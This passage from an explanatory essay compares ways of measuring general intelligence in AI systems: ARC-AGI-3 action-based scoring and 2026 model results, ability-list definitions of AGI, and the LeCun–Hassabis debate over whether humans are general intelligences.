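The March figure comes from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the July figure from its *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

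The models' scores of below 1% in March exaggerate their gap with people because the scoring squares the ratio of human actions to model actions. A model that finishes every level in ten times as many actions as a person scores only 1%. By September, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It turned the games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them, so it matched people without obviously playing as they do.

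The difference between the last two columns depends on what the model can remember. In the official set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves, while the developer's software also preserves its reasoning between moves. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the developer's set-up is arguably closer to the human test, but the official one makes it easier to compare models from different companies. The 30-point difference for GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much a human comparison can depend on what the tester counts as part of the agent.

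Training could also raise scores without making a model more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than on ARC. It did worse than that model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar puzzles, though The Decoder notes that the Witness results don't show what data Anthropic used. Chollet's formula would correct for such training by counting it as priors, but ARC's scoring counts only actions.

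### Lists of human abilities

Another approach compares machines with people ability by ability. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of how human test scores are related, and give ten areas equal weight. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework also has ten faculties and compares AI systems with human baselines.

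A list of this kind shows uneven abilities that a single average would hide. A system might outperform nearly everyone in mathematics and still be unable to remember what happened yesterday. Human data also give each score a clear meaning.

Adding up the scores makes the total depend on how abilities are divided into areas. Three of the ten equally weighted areas in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition concern memory, so memory counts for 30% of the total. If they had treated memory as one area among eight, it would have counted for 12.5%. Reporting the ten results separately would avoid this problem, but someone would still have chosen which areas to include.

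The list comes from research on people, so it can omit abilities that people lack. A machine that navigates by echoes, as a bat does, gets no credit for that ability unless the ability also helps with a human task. "Well-educated" narrows the standard further, because societies differ on what counts as a good education. These limits matter little to someone who wants to know whether a machine can replace an office worker, but they make the list a poor guide to the intelligence of animals such as bats.

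### Are humans general?

These measures use people as the model of general intelligence, or at least as the most useful reference point. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the idea that people are a model of general intelligence, arguing that human intelligence is specialised. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence" and called brains "extremely general".

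LeCun and three co-authors answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents Hassabis's argument as an appeal to Turing machines. On this view, a brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a much stronger requirement, so Hassabis could say that humans are general without claiming that they would do well on Υ.

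Goldfeder and colleagues accept the distinction but think people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are equivalent to Turing machines, and argue that even if they were, limited time, memory and attention would restrict people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. He looks brilliant beside other humans, but an ordinary computer can play far better, so they conclude that humans as a species are bad at chess.

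Much of this disagreement depends on whether time counts. A patient person with enough paper could carry out a chess engine's instructions by hand and beat Carlsen. If the engine needs ten billion instructions per move and the person carries out one per second, each move will take more than 300 years. Hassabis's claim can allow that much time, but Goldfeder and colleagues' claim does not. Υ would also allow it if the paper counted as part of the agent, because its environments wait for every action.

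Neither argument shows how general people are compared with other agents. A laptop can also run any program, given unlimited time and memory, so that ability does not set brains apart. Every finite system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, so that limit does not show that humans are unusually specialised. Comparing how general agents are would require testing them on the same varied tasks, and the anYnt comparison of 20 people with one algorithm was much too narrow for that.

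Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise existing definitions of AGI. They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject definitions based on human abilities because those abilities are not truly general. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. This is a fair objection to perfect universal intelligence as an engineering target, but Υ does not require perfection, since even agents with low scores can be compared.

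They propose aiming for *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* instead. A system has it if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. Like Chollet, they see humans as specialised and emphasise learning. But Chollet wants to measure AI against people, while they think doing so could limit evaluation to human tasks and constraints.

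The first half of their own definition still measures systems against people, since a system has to outperform them. The second half depends on the word "useful", and they say they have not yet defined utility precisely. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible standards. With either one, which non-human abilities matter would depend on human interests. Without such a standard, they would have to include an unlimited number of useless tasks, which they wanted to avoid.

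### What each approach can compare

Suppose engineers want to compare a warehouse robot, a program that outperforms people at everything people can do, and another program that does the same and also excels at seven-dimensional puzzles.

A human benchmark works very well for assessing the robot. It can show which parts of a warehouse worker's job the robot can do, anyone can check the result by watching the robot work, and nobody has to agree on a universal machine first. The benchmark works poorly for comparing the two programs. ARC caps the score for each level, so once a system is comfortably better than the human baseline, further improvement adds little or nothing. A test made up only of human tasks also leaves out seven-dimensional puzzles, so the two programs would get about the same score.

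Υ can in principle give the two programs different scores, because its environments include the puzzles. But which program scores higher could depend on the reference machine, and the engineers would have to use a sample of environments, which might contain few such puzzles or none. Υ covers minds and abilities that a human benchmark leaves out, but its rankings are less certain and harder to interpret.

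The goal-free measures also apply to abilities beyond human ones. A system would score on Choi's formula for producing independent solutions to seven-dimensional puzzles, and Fagan's would give the energy each system needs to process information for a given amount of work. Neither would measure whether the puzzles were worth solving or whether work in the warehouse was worth more. If the engineers only want to reduce their electricity bill, Fagan's ratio may be enough once they have specified the work. To rank the three systems by intelligence, they would have to decide how much each kind of success matters, which Υ specifies through its weights.

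Stating a human standard openly does not make it neutral. ARC favours people far more directly than Υ does, through its choice of games and its baseline, but its openness lets users see what the comparison means. Using people as the standard is not a bias when the question is about people, such as whether AI has caught up with them at learning unfamiliar games, but treating the same score as a measure of intelligence in every possible mind is.

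Benchmarks based on human performance also need replacing as machines improve. *ARC-AGI-3* says the series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and human-level ability, so a version that AI systems have mastered is no longer useful for this. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. A human baseline will probably be harder to establish for those tasks, since few people can produce a new idea on request in the roughly 20 minutes that ARC-AGI-3 allows per game.
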